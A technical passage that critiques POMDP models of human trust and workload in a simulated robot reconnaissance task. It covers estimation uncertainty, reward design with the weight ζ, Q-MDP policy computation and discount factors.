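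The first building in each mission has no previous building to supply the last experience, so the 588 missions contain 8,232 moves from one building to the next. They are spread unevenly over the 12 actions:

| Last report | Number of actions | Expected moves per action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | About 960 |
| Faulty | 6 | About 410 |

Some of each action's moves start with the user in high trust, and the rest start with the user in low trust. If a fifth start in low trust, a rare action provides only about 82 moves for estimating the chance that low trust becomes high. If the true chance is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±11 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the same 196 people supply all the moves and each person's choices tend to be similar.

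These margins matter because a controller uses the differences between transparency levels. For heavy-armour recommendations, the chances of ending in high trust all lie between 91% and 100%, so the levels differ by less than 9 points. With 82 moves per level and true chances of about 95%, the margin on the difference between two levels would be about 7 points. The levels could easily rank differently for low-trust users in another sample.

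All three exceptions to the transition patterns occurred when the robot recommended heavy armour after an error. This was one of the rarer situations, so the exceptions may be partly noise. But light-armour recommendations after an error were just as rare and followed the general patterns, so the small sample does not prove that the exceptions are spurious.

The article gives no margins of error for its transition probabilities. A researcher could estimate them with the bootstrap, which means drawing 196 people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, refitting the model, and doing this several hundred times. If medium transparency ranks first in 95% of the refits, a designer can rely on that ranking, but at 50% the controller's choice between the levels is close to arbitrary.

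### Local optima and unlabelled states

Baum-Welch improves the likelihood at every round, but it can stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Where it stops depends on the starting guess. If the guess makes the two states identical in every respect, they stay identical and the algorithm never separates high trust from low. A genetic algorithm explores more widely, but it relies on chance and does not guarantee the best solution either.

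The usual precaution is to run the search from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. If the best few runs agree on the parameters, the result is probably sound. If they reach nearly the same likelihood with different transition probabilities, the data are not enough to tell which probabilities are right. Akash and colleagues report no repeated runs. The risk is smaller for trust, because its states nearly match people's visible choices. For workload, the response-time curves overlap and the search covers 31 parameters.

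The states have no labels, even in the best solution, because swapping the two states along with all their probabilities leaves the likelihood unchanged. A researcher has to decide afterwards that the state with more agreement is high trust and the one with slower responses is high workload. This is easy to do consistently with two states and one signal each, but harder when several hidden states share the same signals.

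Later work at Purdue addressed this in the model's design. The thesis *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction* describes a model of trust and self-confidence whose emission probabilities have an asymmetrical structure, so that each combination of states produces a recognisable pattern of observations. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) also tied the state called "trust" to participants' own ratings.

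### Pooling different people

When one model is fitted to everyone's pooled data, lasting differences between people can look like changes within them. If half the participants always agreed with the robot and the other half never did, the fit would have a high-trust state and a low-trust state that people hardly ever leave, even though nobody's trust changed. Trust would look very persistent, when in fact the participants were two different kinds of people. Habitually slow readers could make high workload look persistent in the same way.

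*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) cites models fitted to individuals, to clusters of people and to whole populations. An individual model avoids the problem but needs far more data from each user. In the 2020 study, each person supplied only about two moves for each of the rarer actions, far too few to estimate a transition probability. Clusters are a compromise, and *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* found that two clusters described its sample best.

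### Checking predictions on new people

The likelihood measures how well a model fits the data used to fit it. Adding parameters almost always raises it, even when they capture only random variation in the sample. A fairer test is to leave some people out, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the choices and response times of those left out. The split has to be between people because, if some of a person's buildings are used for fitting and others for testing, the model can score well by fitting that person's habits.

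Akash and colleagues report no such test for the 2020 model. They recruited new people for the controller trials, but analysed the time participants lost through their decisions and the time they took to respond, not how accurately the model predicted their behaviour. A controller's performance in such a trial doesn't establish how good its model is, because a policy based on a poor model can happen to suit the task and one based on a good model can still do badly.

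This kind of behaviour seems hard to predict, judging by results from a related model. Yuh (2021) used a genetic algorithm to fit a POMDP of trust and self-confidence and scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case in which something happened above a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.72 for whether people relied on the automation, 0.69 for trust and 0.62 for self-confidence, which is better than guessing but leaves a lot of behaviour unexplained. The task and model were different, so these results don't show how the 2020 model would have scored.

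A good test would also compare the POMDP with simpler models. In the reconnaissance task, one such model could predict that people always accept heavy armour and accept light armour at a fixed rate. If the POMDP predicted new people's choices no better than this model did, its estimates of trust would be of little use to a controller, however well it fitted the original data.

### Training on fixed displays for a controller that switches

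In the data, every user who saw the thermal images at one building had also seen them at the previous building in that mission. The fitted probabilities therefore describe what happens when a display continues, but choosing when to change the display requires estimates of what happens after a change, for example when images appear after several recommendations shown alone.

Switching the display could itself affect people's behaviour. People may respond more slowly at first while they find the information they need on a new screen. They may pay more attention to evidence that has just appeared than to evidence they have seen ten times in a row. Or they may take the images as a warning and trust the recommendation less before they have looked at them. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers sometimes changed the display rapidly, that the model leaves out the effect of these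 changes, and that this effect may not be negligible.

Fixed displays also make it harder to compare the levels, even though their order was random, because the group assigned displays at random to missions but not to users in a particular state. Someone who responds slowly to a bare recommendation may be a habitually slow decision-maker and is likely to be slow again at the next building, whereas someone who responds slowly to the medium display may only have been reading the sensor bar and may soon speed up. Medium transparency would then appear to relieve high workload better than low transparency, although switching the habitually slow user to the medium display would not help them. This could account for some of medium transparency's apparent advantage.

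Choosing the transparency level at random for each building would address both problems. Users in any state would be equally likely to see each display next, so a researcher could compare the effects directly. To capture the effect of switching, the model could also include the previous display as part of the action. That would triple the number of actions to 36 and the transition probabilities to 72 for trust and 72 for workload. With the same number of participants, each of the rarer actions would have only about 137 moves, so the study would need roughly three times as many people to keep the estimates as precise. Akash and colleagues suggest retraining the model on data that include changes of display, but the controllers they tested in 2020 used the probabilities from fixed displays.

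## Writing the reward: how trust is weighed against workload

The fitted model predicts how each display is likely to change a user's trust and workload, but a designer has to specify through the reward which changes are worth having. The Purdue group's 2018 rewards gave trust a value of its own, but by 2020 the group valued it only for its effect on the time users gain or lose through their decisions.

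### Rewarding trust for its own sake

Akash and colleagues compared two sets of penalties in the 2018 version of the task, where protective gear adds 10 seconds to a search and meeting danger without it adds two minutes.

| Event | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User ends up in low trust | −1 | −1 |
| User ends up in high workload | −1 | −1 |
| User's false alarm (gear worn, no danger) | 0 | −25 |
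| User's miss (no gear, danger present) | 0 | −250 |

The false alarms and misses in this table are the user's errors, not the robot's. A user can miss a danger by accepting a faulty all-clear or rejecting a correct warning.

Case 1 gives the same reward whether the user trusts a correct all-clear or trusts a faulty one and loses two minutes. Since the robot was wrong 20% of the time, this is a poor goal for a mission. The group used Case 1 as a comparison and concluded that raising trust does not always help. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) likewise suggest in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* that maximising trust may not improve a team's performance.

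Case 1 rewards a means instead of an end. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found this problem in at least 13 of the 19 publications on self-driving cars that they reviewed. One reward, for example, penalised lane changes. Avoiding lane changes usually makes driving smoother, but the penalty would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Rewarding trust has the same flaw, because it favours trust in the robot even when the robot is wrong.

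The reward in Case 2 also includes outcomes. Wearing the gear unnecessarily adds 10 seconds, and a miss adds 110 seconds more than wearing the gear would have. The respective penalties of 25 and 250 points are nearly proportional to these times, at roughly 2.3 to 2.5 points per second. At that rate, the 1-point penalties for low trust and high workload are each worth only about 0.4 seconds, so trust has almost no value in itself.

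The value of a quick answer can also be measured in seconds. In the 2020 fit, high workload added 2.27 seconds to the average response. If the difference was similar in 2018, Case 2 weighted a second of response time about a fifth as heavily as a second lost to an error.

### Counting decisions in seconds

The 2020 reward has no separate term for trust. Akash and colleagues wanted users to decide correctly, however reliable the robot was, and to decide quickly. They scored each decision by the time it costs in the reconnaissance mission:

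| | Light armour | Heavy armour |
|---|---|---|
| No gunmen | −3 | −7 |
| Gunmen present | −23 | −7 |

A POMDP's reward has to depend on the user's hidden state and the controller's action, but the values in this table depend on what the user wears and what is in the building. The group therefore converted the table into a reward by taking averages, in three steps.

**1. Find the chance of gunmen, given the robot's report.** Gunmen are present in half the buildings, and the robot misses them 30% of the time. It correctly reports an empty building 70% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of gunmen after an all-clear is:

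p(gunmen | all-clear) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3

The same calculation gives 0.7 after a report of gunmen.

**2. We then average the time that agreeing and disagreeing take.** After a light-armour recommendation, agreeing takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, and disagreeing takes 7. After a heavy-armour recommendation, agreeing takes 7 seconds. Disagreeing means wearing light armour with a 70% chance of gunmen, and takes 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 seconds on average.

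**3. The reward weights these costs by how often each trust state leads to agreement.** In the fitted model, a high-trust user agrees 97.87% of the time and a low-trust user 0.29%. After a light-armour recommendation, the reward for high trust is therefore −(0.9787 × 9 + 0.0213 × 7), or −8.96.

| Recommendation | Cost of agreeing | Cost of disagreeing | R_T in high trust | R_T in low trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
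| Light armour | 9 s | 7 s | −8.96 | −7.01 |
| Heavy armour | 7 s | 17 s | −7.21 | −16.97 |

In symbols, the decision reward is:

R_T(s′, a) = Σₒ Σₓ E(o|s′) · p(x|a) · R_D(g(a, o), x)

Here s′ is the user's trust state after the robot's report, a is the recommendation, o is agreement or disagreement, and x is the presence or absence of gunmen. The function g gives the armour that results from the recommendation and the user's response, and R_D is the table of times above.

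The response-time reward, R_W, is the negative of the average response time in the user's workload state, so it equals −0.70 in low workload and −2.97 in high workload.

### What ζ means

The total reward combines the two parts:

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

Akash and colleagues describe ζ as a weight that should be higher when a correct decision matters more than a fast one. Because both parts are in seconds, it also has a more concrete meaning as an exchange rate. One second of decision cost counts as much as ζ / (1 − ζ) seconds of response time. The group computed policies for three values:

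| ζ | Response time equal to 1 s of decision cost | Response time worth spending to avoid a certain miss | Response time worth spending to avoid needless heavy armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| 0.91 | 10 s | 162 s | 40 s |
| 0.95 | 19 s | 304 s | 76 s |

Moving from 0.91 to 0.95 on this scale nearly doubles how much a second lost through a decision counts relative to the rest of the reward, even though the change looks small.

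At 0.50, the reward is minus half the total time. Halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so without discounting the controller would try to minimise total time. The group used a discount factor of 0.9375, so it instead tries to minimise discounted time, in which the fifteenth building counts for about 40% as much as the first. A mission of fixed length doesn't need this discount, because a second lost at the last building delays the mission as much as one lost at the first. Knox and colleagues note that researchers generally consider an undiscounted total the right measure for tasks with a definite end.

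Akash and colleagues say that a weight of 0.50 gives decisions and response times "equal importance". At that weight, a second of decision cost counts as much as a second of response time, but trust has the larger effect on the reward. After a heavy-armour recommendation, the two trust states differ by 9.8 seconds of decision cost, while the two workload states differ by only 2.3 seconds of response time.

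After a light-armour recommendation, the gain and loss from showing the thermal images are nearly equal. Suppose that showing them were certain to move a user from high trust to low trust and from low workload to high. The reward would then weigh a saving of 1.95 seconds in decision cost against an extra 2.27 seconds of response time, so the images would be a bad choice at ζ = 0.50 and a good one above 0.54. In practice, showing the images changes these states only some of the time, and the effects carry over to later buildings, but this comparison helps explain why the policy for ζ = 0.50 never shows them.

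### Why the reward gives no credit for good judgement

Akash and colleagues want users to follow the robot when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. Their reward is the same for a user who does this and one who rejects an equal share of recommendations at random. They do not discuss this limitation, but it follows from the formula.

The chance of agreement, E(o|s′), depends only on the user's trust, and the chance of gunmen, p(x|a), only on the robot's report. Multiplying the two assumes that, for a given recommendation, a user is equally likely to agree whether it is right or wrong. This assumption is explicit in the 2018 proof, which treats the true situation as independent of the user's judgement.

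The assumption is reasonable when the aid gives only a recommendation, because the user has no other evidence about the building. It fails when the user can see gunmen in a thermal image. The group's notation includes transparency as an input to R_T, but transparency doesn't affect its value. Showing the images can change the reward only by changing the user's trust or workload.

Under this reward, low trust is therefore better by about 2 seconds when the robot recommends light armour, and high trust is better by about 10 seconds when it recommends heavy armour. Both lead the user to choose heavy armour, so the ideal user ignores the robot and is always cautious, rather than calibrating trust to the robot's 70% reliability.

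An example with invented numbers shows how much the formula can leave out. Suppose a user studies the images after light-armour recommendations, rejects 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones. The user's real average cost is:

- **When gunmen are present (30% of cases):** 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 23 = 10.2 seconds
- **When the building is empty (70%):** 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4 seconds
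- **Overall:** 0.3 × 10.2 + 0.7 × 3.4 = 5.44 seconds

This user rejects 31% of the recommendations. The formula uses only that overall rate, so it gives 0.69 × 9 + 0.31 × 7 = 8.38 seconds, which is 2.94 seconds too high. This error makes a skilled user look worse than one who always wears heavy armour.

If a user rejects a share r_f of faulty recommendations and a share r_c of correct ones, the formula overstates the time penalty by 4.2 × (r_f − r_c) seconds, where 4.2 is 0.3 × 0.7 × 20. The error is zero when the two shares are equal, which means the user can't tell correct recommendations from faulty ones. It is largest when the user rejects every faulty recommendation and accepts every correct one.

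Over a mission of 15 buildings, three benchmark strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Actual decision reward | Reward according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always wear heavy armour | −105 s | −105 s |
| Always follow the robot | −120 s | −120 s |
| Judge every building correctly | −75 s | −138 s |

The formula ranks the best strategy last because it scores a person who judges every recommendation correctly as if they agreed with 70% of recommendations at random. Random disagreement incurs a large penalty when the robot has reported gunmen.

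Always wearing heavy armour takes 30 seconds longer than perfect judgement. About 21 of those seconds come from wearing heavy armour after correct all-clears, and the other 9 from accepting the robot's false alarms. Evidence that helps people recognise a correct all-clear is therefore especially valuable in this task, but the formula penalises agreement with an all-clear.

Perfect judgement is an upper limit that users can't realistically be expected to reach. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes between judging reliance by whether the user accepted advice that turned out to be right and judging it by whether the user deferred to the AI when it could be expected to do better than they would alone. The 75-second benchmark uses the first standard, and meeting it requires knowing what is in each building. By the second standard, a user who sees only the recommendation is right to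 ignore the robot and wear heavy armour, even though most of its all-clears are correct.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following an AI's advice too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell when the advice is good. The Purdue reward represents only the first kind. The definition of appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* requires users to recognise which advice is correct and act on that recognition, which an overall rate of agreement can't measure.

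The controller may still choose a useful display. In the fitted model, the images tend to lower high trust after light-armour recommendations, and the reward favours low trust there, so a policy that puts enough weight on decisions will sometimes show the images. It does so because they make users reject light armour, whether or not the rejections occur in the right buildings. After heavy-armour recommendations, the images could expose false alarms, but the reward counts every rejection as a loss of 10 seconds on average.

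A designer could fix the formula by letting the chance of agreement depend on the display and on whether the recommendation is correct. With two trust states, three transparency levels and correct or incorrect recommendations, this would take 12 emission probabilities instead of two, or 24 if light and heavy recommendations also had separate values. The simulation determines what is in each building, so the group could estimate these probabilities from the choices it already recorded. The reward for a display would then include any improvement in the user's judgement.

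This flaw affects how the controller chooses displays, but not how the group scored its trials. The group calculated those scores from the armour participants actually chose and what was in the building, so good judgement does count towards them.

### The same problem in the 2018 penalties

Case 2 has the same structure. The robot was right 80% of the time, so the chance of danger after an all-clear was 20%. Leaving out the small penalties for trust and workload, the expected penalties are:

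| Robot's report | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | 50 | 20 |
| Danger | 5 | 200 |

The formula favours distrusting an all-clear and trusting a warning, both of which mean wearing the gear. Over 14 buildings, a user who always wore it would lose 175 points, and one who always followed the robot would lose 385. A perfect judge would lose 616 points, but should lose none because they make no errors.

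A more reliable robot would change which fixed response is best. With the 2020 time penalties, agreeing with an all-clear becomes worthwhile once the robot is right more than 80% of the time. With the 2018 penalties, the threshold is about 91%. Above these thresholds, trusting every recommendation is the best fixed response under the formula, which still includes no reward for catching the robot's remaining errors.

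### Choosing ζ

The mission's instructions imply ζ = 0.50, because participants had to search all the buildings as fast as possible, and a second spent deciding delays them as much as a second spent searching. Akash and colleagues do not say why they also chose 0.91 and 0.95, though comparing the three values shows how the policy changes as decisions become more important.

A designer might want a higher ζ because a real injury is much worse than a 20-second delay. Raising ζ is a clumsy way to account for this because it gives more weight to all time lost through armour choices, including the 4 seconds lost by wearing heavy armour in an empty building. At 0.95, the controller would accept up to 76 seconds of extra response time to avoid that small delay. A larger injury penalty in the time table would address the concern directly. It would also make heavy armour preferable at lower levels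 of risk, whereas changing ζ does not affect how light and heavy armour rank.

Values below 0.50, which the group did not test, may also be justified. The group originally tracked workload because overload tires people and harms their performance, but the reward counts only the seconds a slow response takes. If high workload also causes fatigue that leads to mistakes later, and the model doesn't capture those mistakes, the penalty for each second of response time should be larger than the lost time alone would justify.

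Knox and colleagues propose checking a reward by finding its indifference points, the odds at which a gamble and a safe option have the same expected reward. For the reconnaissance task, a designer could ask how much an extra 5 seconds of reading must reduce the risk of a miss to be worthwhile. Under this reward, the required reduction is 31 percentage points at ζ = 0.50, 3.1 at 0.91 and 1.6 at 0.95. People who know the job can judge which of these trade-offs is sensible much more easily than they can choose a value of ζ between 0 and 1.

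Knox and colleagues could apply the method to nine published rewards from self-driving research, and it revealed serious problems. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. None required driving safer than the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

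They also warn against adjusting weights until the resulting behaviour looks right. All eight research teams that described their process to them had done this. A weight chosen this way may suit only the simulation and algorithm used to tune it. For example, a designer might raise ζ to make a faulty model show more evidence, when the problem is that the model doesn't account for the evidence's effects. The same ζ could produce bad choices once someone corrects the model.

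Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, use a POMDP to decide when an AI should give advice. Their reward needs no weight because it counts only correct decisions. It has no separate penalty for unnecessary advice, but in their user model such advice makes the user less likely to pay attention later, when advice might prevent a mistake. In one simulation of 100 decisions, 91% were correct under the adaptive policy, compared with 85% when the AI always advised and 77% when it never did.

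These results come entirely from simulated users, and the simulated AI never makes a mistake. The advantage also depends on the assumptions about the user. When simulated users were right only 70% or 80% of the time on familiar tasks, the best policy was to advise every time. With this approach, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty but must estimate how quickly unnecessary advice drives people away. The reward also leaves out the user's time, so it would need another term for tasks where seconds matter.

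### Who should choose it

The people affected by the trade-off may disagree about it. In a real reconnaissance mission, the soldier bears the risk of injury, while the commander may care more about delay. Knox and colleagues argue that a reward should reflect the interests of everyone with a stake in the outcome, and that the right balance can differ between settings.

Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested what happens in a very similar task when the system giving advice adopts the user's priorities. In the study, 54 students searched simulated buildings with advice on whether to send in an armoured robot for protection. Using the robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it reduced health. The advice depended on how much weight the system gave to health and to time. One version assumed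 that users shared its weights. Another learned their weights from their choices but used them only to predict behaviour, and a third adopted the learned weights as its own.

In the experiment with 24 students, the system began with no information about what people usually prefer. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 when the system adopted the user's weights and 0.42 and 0.45 in the other versions. Participants also reported less workload when the system adopted their weights, but team performance did not differ significantly. In the other experiment, with 30 students, the system began with a good estimate from earlier participants. Adopting individual weights then brought no measurable benefit, and participants were less willing to rely on that version than on the one that learned nothing.

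The Michigan weights changed what the system recommended, whereas ζ changes how much evidence accompanies a recommendation, so the results may not apply to ζ. The results do suggest that asking a group of typical users about their priorities could work nearly as well as learning each person's. Trust was higher without a clear gain in performance, so the higher trust is not a benefit in itself.

A difference between the robot's weights and the user's may matter more when the stakes are high. In simulations reported in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), such a difference reduced trust only slightly when threats were rare but much more when they were common. In a study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks when a robot mistook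 a cautious person for a risk-taker, or the reverse.

Learning ζ from behaviour would be difficult in the Purdue task, because the controller already uses slow responses as a sign of workload. A user who takes a long time over the images may be overloaded or may think accuracy is worth the time, and these explanations call for opposite changes to the display. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) makes a related point about software that assists people while they wait for an AI agent to finish a task. Someone who ignores help during one demanding wait has not asked for less of it, and a system that quietly adjusts itself gives them no chance to explain. The paper suggests letting users write and edit their own rules.

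For a decision aid, the choice could reasonably be split. Whoever is responsible for the mission would set the penalty for an injury, since an injury affects more than the user. Users could say how much extra reading time they would accept for a given reduction in risk, and the designer could convert their answers into ζ.

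## Computing the policy and running it trial by trial

The designer does most of the computing before a mission starts, by working out how much each display is worth for each kind of user. During the mission, the controller only updates its belief after each answer and looks up the best display for the next building.

### Updating the belief: predict, then correct

The update follows the same two steps as the toy example. The controller first predicts the user's state from the transition probabilities, then uses the emission probabilities to correct the prediction once the user has answered. In symbols:

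b′(s′) = E(o|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s, a) b(s) / (the same product summed over all s′)

The model treats trust and workload separately, so the controller can keep its belief as two numbers, the chance of high trust and the chance of high workload. Multiplying them gives the chance of each combined state.

Suppose the controller predicts a 50% chance of high workload and the user takes 3 seconds. The fitted response-time curves have a height of 0.162 at that point for high workload and 0.0053 for low workload. The new belief is 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.0053), or about 97%. At 0.8 seconds the heights are 0.247 and 0.743, so the belief falls to 25%. The same calculation gives these results, always starting from a predicted 50%:

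| Behaviour | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| User agrees | 99.7% high trust |
| User disagrees | 2% high trust |
| Response in 0.5 s | 9% high workload |
| Response in 0.8 s | 25% high workload |
| Response in 1.19 s | 50% high workload |
| Response in 2 s | 83% high workload |
| Response in 3 s | 97% high workload |

After most answers, the trust estimate depends almost entirely on the answer just given. Even if the controller had predicted only a 10% chance of high trust, one agreement would raise it to 97%. The estimate is therefore nearly the same for a user who has agreed ten times in a row and one who has just agreed after nine refusals. The transition probabilities matter mainly for forecasting the next answer, and earlier answers add very little to that forecast. The workload estimate retains more history, because a response time of about 1.2 seconds leaves the prediction unchanged.

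The exception is a user who rejects a heavy-armour recommendation. The fitted chance of high trust after such a recommendation is always above 91%, and one disagreement lowers the belief in high trust only from 91% to 18%, from 97% to 41%, or from 99% to 68%. High-trust users disagree about 2% of the time, so when the model predicts that nearly everyone is in high trust, a disagreement is about as likely to come from a high-trust user as from one who has lost trust.

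These percentages are only as accurate as the fitted probabilities, which describe an average participant. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, avoid assigning probabilities to states. Their estimator keeps a set of all the levels of trust, perceived risk and workload that are compatible with a driver's actions and reports, given limits on the model's error. In a driving simulator with 20 people, it was better than a particle filter, a common probabilistic method, at predicting whether they would rely on the automation at all four forecast lengths tested. But Q-MDP needs probabilities to weigh states, so a controller based on sets would need a different rule for choosing actions, such as preparing for the worst case.

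### Working out what each display is worth

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced the Q-MDP method, which assumes that the controller will see the user's state after the next action. This reduces the hard problem of planning with beliefs to an ordinary Markov decision process with four visible states. In the Purdue version, a standard solution would let the controller choose freely among all 12 actions, but the controller can change only the display.

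Akash and colleagues deal with this by averaging over the parts that the controller can't choose. Half of the recommendations are for light armour and 30% of reports are wrong, so the four combinations of recommendation and last experience have these probabilities:

| | Last report correct | Last report faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 35% | 15% |
| Heavy armour | 35% | 15% |

The computation then runs as follows:

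1. Give each of the four states a starting value, such as zero.
2. For each state and each of the 12 actions, add the expected reward to the discounted value of the state in which the user is likely to end up. This gives 48 numbers, called Q-values.
3. For each state and display, average the Q-values over the four combinations in the table.
4. Set the value of each state to the highest of its three averages.
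5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values stop changing.

In symbols, with τ for the display:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a) · [R(s′, a) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = max over τ of Σ p(recommendation, experience) · Q(s, [recommendation, experience, τ])

This procedure is called value iteration. Each round reduces the error to at most 0.9375 of its previous size, so about 107 rounds cut it by a factor of a thousand. With so few states, a computer finishes almost instantly.

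During the mission, the controller has access to the recommendation and whether the last report was right. It weights the Q-values for that combination by its belief and selects the display with the highest total. For example, if the belief is 99.7% for high trust and 25% for high workload, the weights are about 0.75 for high trust with low workload, 0.25 for high trust with high workload, and almost zero for the two low-trust states.

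Step 4 picks one display for each state by averaging over the robot's possible recommendations, as if the controller had to choose before the robot reported. In the mission, the controller chooses after the report. Suppose that in one state, medium transparency would save 10 seconds after a light-armour recommendation and 4 after a heavy one, while low transparency would save 6 and 8. If the two recommendations are equally likely, both displays average 7 seconds, so step 4 would record 7. A controller that waits for the recommendation can use medium transparency after a light-armour recommendation and low after a heavy one, saving an average of 9 seconds.

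The published equations therefore underestimate future value whenever the best display depends on the recommendation. This changes the policy only if the underestimate is larger for some states than for others, and the article does not indicate how often that happens. Finding the best display for each combination before averaging would correct the error.

The probabilities of the uncontrollable parts must also suit the task. For the reconnaissance mission, they follow from the robot's reliability and the even chance of gunmen. Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) later modeled supervised driving in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*. They treated every combination of reliability and scene complexity as equally likely, and noted that knowledge of the route could give better probabilities.

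### The discount factor

The group set the discount factor from the length of a mission. With N buildings, it used

γ = N / (N + 1) = 15/16 = 0.9375

so that a reward about 15 buildings away has a weight close to 1/e, or 37%. The exact figure is 38%. The same rule gave 14/15 for the 14-building missions of 2018. In the driving model, which takes 25 steps per second, it gave 25/26, so rewards lose most of their weight within about a second.

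Value iteration with a discount factor assumes that the task never ends. At the first building, 38% of the total discount weight falls on buildings after the fifteenth, which is the last. At the fifteenth, the share is 94%. Near the end of the mission, the controller may therefore choose a display for its effect on the user's trust at buildings that the user will never reach.

A designer who knows the mission's length can avoid this by working backwards from the last building and saving a separate set of Q-values for each building. This takes 15 rounds of the same calculation and 720 stored numbers, and it removes the need for a discount factor.

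### What Q-MDP gives up

A Q-MDP policy assumes that the user's state will be known after the next action, so it places no value on gathering information about that state. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls such policies inherently sub-optimal because a good policy has to balance learning about the state against collecting rewards.

The assumption can also make a useless action look attractive. In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) give an example in which an agent must guess which of two equally likely states it is in. A correct guess earns 1 point, so guessing at once is worth 0.5 points on average. The agent can also wait, which earns nothing and gives no information about the state. Q-MDP assigns waiting a value of 0.9 or more, because it assumes that the agent will see the state afterwards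 and be certain to guess correctly. An agent that follows Q-MDP would therefore wait and then face the same choice again.

The reconnaissance task has nothing quite like this. The user answers at every building, whatever the display, and in the fitted model an answer is equally informative at all three transparency levels. The choice of display can therefore improve the controller's estimate only by making the user's next state easier to predict, and the answer soon removes most of the remaining uncertainty about trust.

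*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) notes that methods of this family work quite well when the actions that earn rewards also resolve the uncertainty, which is close to the situation here. The Q-MDP assumption is nearly true for trust, but workload stays less certain, so any loss from the approximation probably comes from workload.

The loss could be larger in tasks where some actions reveal more than others. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot that clears a table while a person watches and can step in. The objects are three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. There is no penalty for dropping a bottle, so even a distrustful person may let the robot take it, and their inaction reveals little about their trust. Reaching for the glass is a better test, but the penalty for dropping it is 9 points.

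Chen and colleagues therefore used a solver that accounts for both the reward an action brings and what it may reveal about trust. When the robot was likely to fail with the glass, the resulting policy sometimes had it fail deliberately with a bottle first, to lower the trust of an overconfident partner. Q-MDP can also plan to change a person's trust, because the transition probabilities include that effect, but it can't plan actions to find out how much the person trusts the robot.

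### Whether the approximation was needed

Akash and colleagues chose Q-MDP because an exact solution could take too long in larger, real applications. The reconnaissance problem itself may have been small enough to solve exactly.

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* reports that, when Q-MDP was new, existing methods had been unable to find satisfactory policies for problems with more than a dozen states. Later point-based solvers save time by computing values only for a limited set of beliefs, chosen to resemble those that would arise under a good policy. SARSOP, the point-based solver used for the table-clearing robot, also computes an upper limit on what any policy could achieve, so a designer can tell how much room for improvement is left.

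Krale and colleagues timed SARSOP on standard test problems:

| Problem | States | Actions | Observations | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 3 | 2 | Under 1 s |
| RockSample (5,3) | 201 | 8 | 3 | Under 1 s |
| Aloha (30) | 90 | 29 | 90 | 45 s |
| K-out-of-N (2) | 16 | 9 | 16 | 616 s |

The number of states is a poor predictor of solving time. Krale and colleagues cut the last figure to 106 seconds by starting the solver from a tighter upper bound.

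To use such a solver for the reconnaissance task, a designer would add the recommendation and last experience to the state as visible parts. The model would then have 16 states and three actions. The designer would also have to sort response times into categories, as was done in 2018. The timings above suggest that computing the policy would take between a second and a few minutes, and the designer would do it only once, before any mission starts.

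An even simpler option is ordinary value iteration on a grid of beliefs, which is feasible because the belief consists of only two percentages. A grid in steps of one percentage point has about 10,000 points for each of the four combinations of recommendation and experience.

The approximation was therefore probably unnecessary for this task, though it may have done little harm. We can't judge the harm from Q-MDP's values. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), they are normally an upper bound on the true values, and the bound can be very loose. In the Tiger problem, where an agent can listen for a tiger before choosing between two doors, SARSOP's policy is worth 19.4 points, while a bound tighter than Q-MDP's is 87.2.

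An overestimate does no damage if it raises the value of every display equally, because the displays' ranking stays the same. Computing both policies, comparing their choices and running them on simulated users would show whether the overestimate does damage. Akash and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Reading the 2018 maps

The group drew each policy as a set of four maps, one for each combination of recommendation and last experience. The horizontal axis is the estimated chance of high trust, the vertical axis is the estimated chance of high workload, and the colour at each point shows which display the controller would choose.

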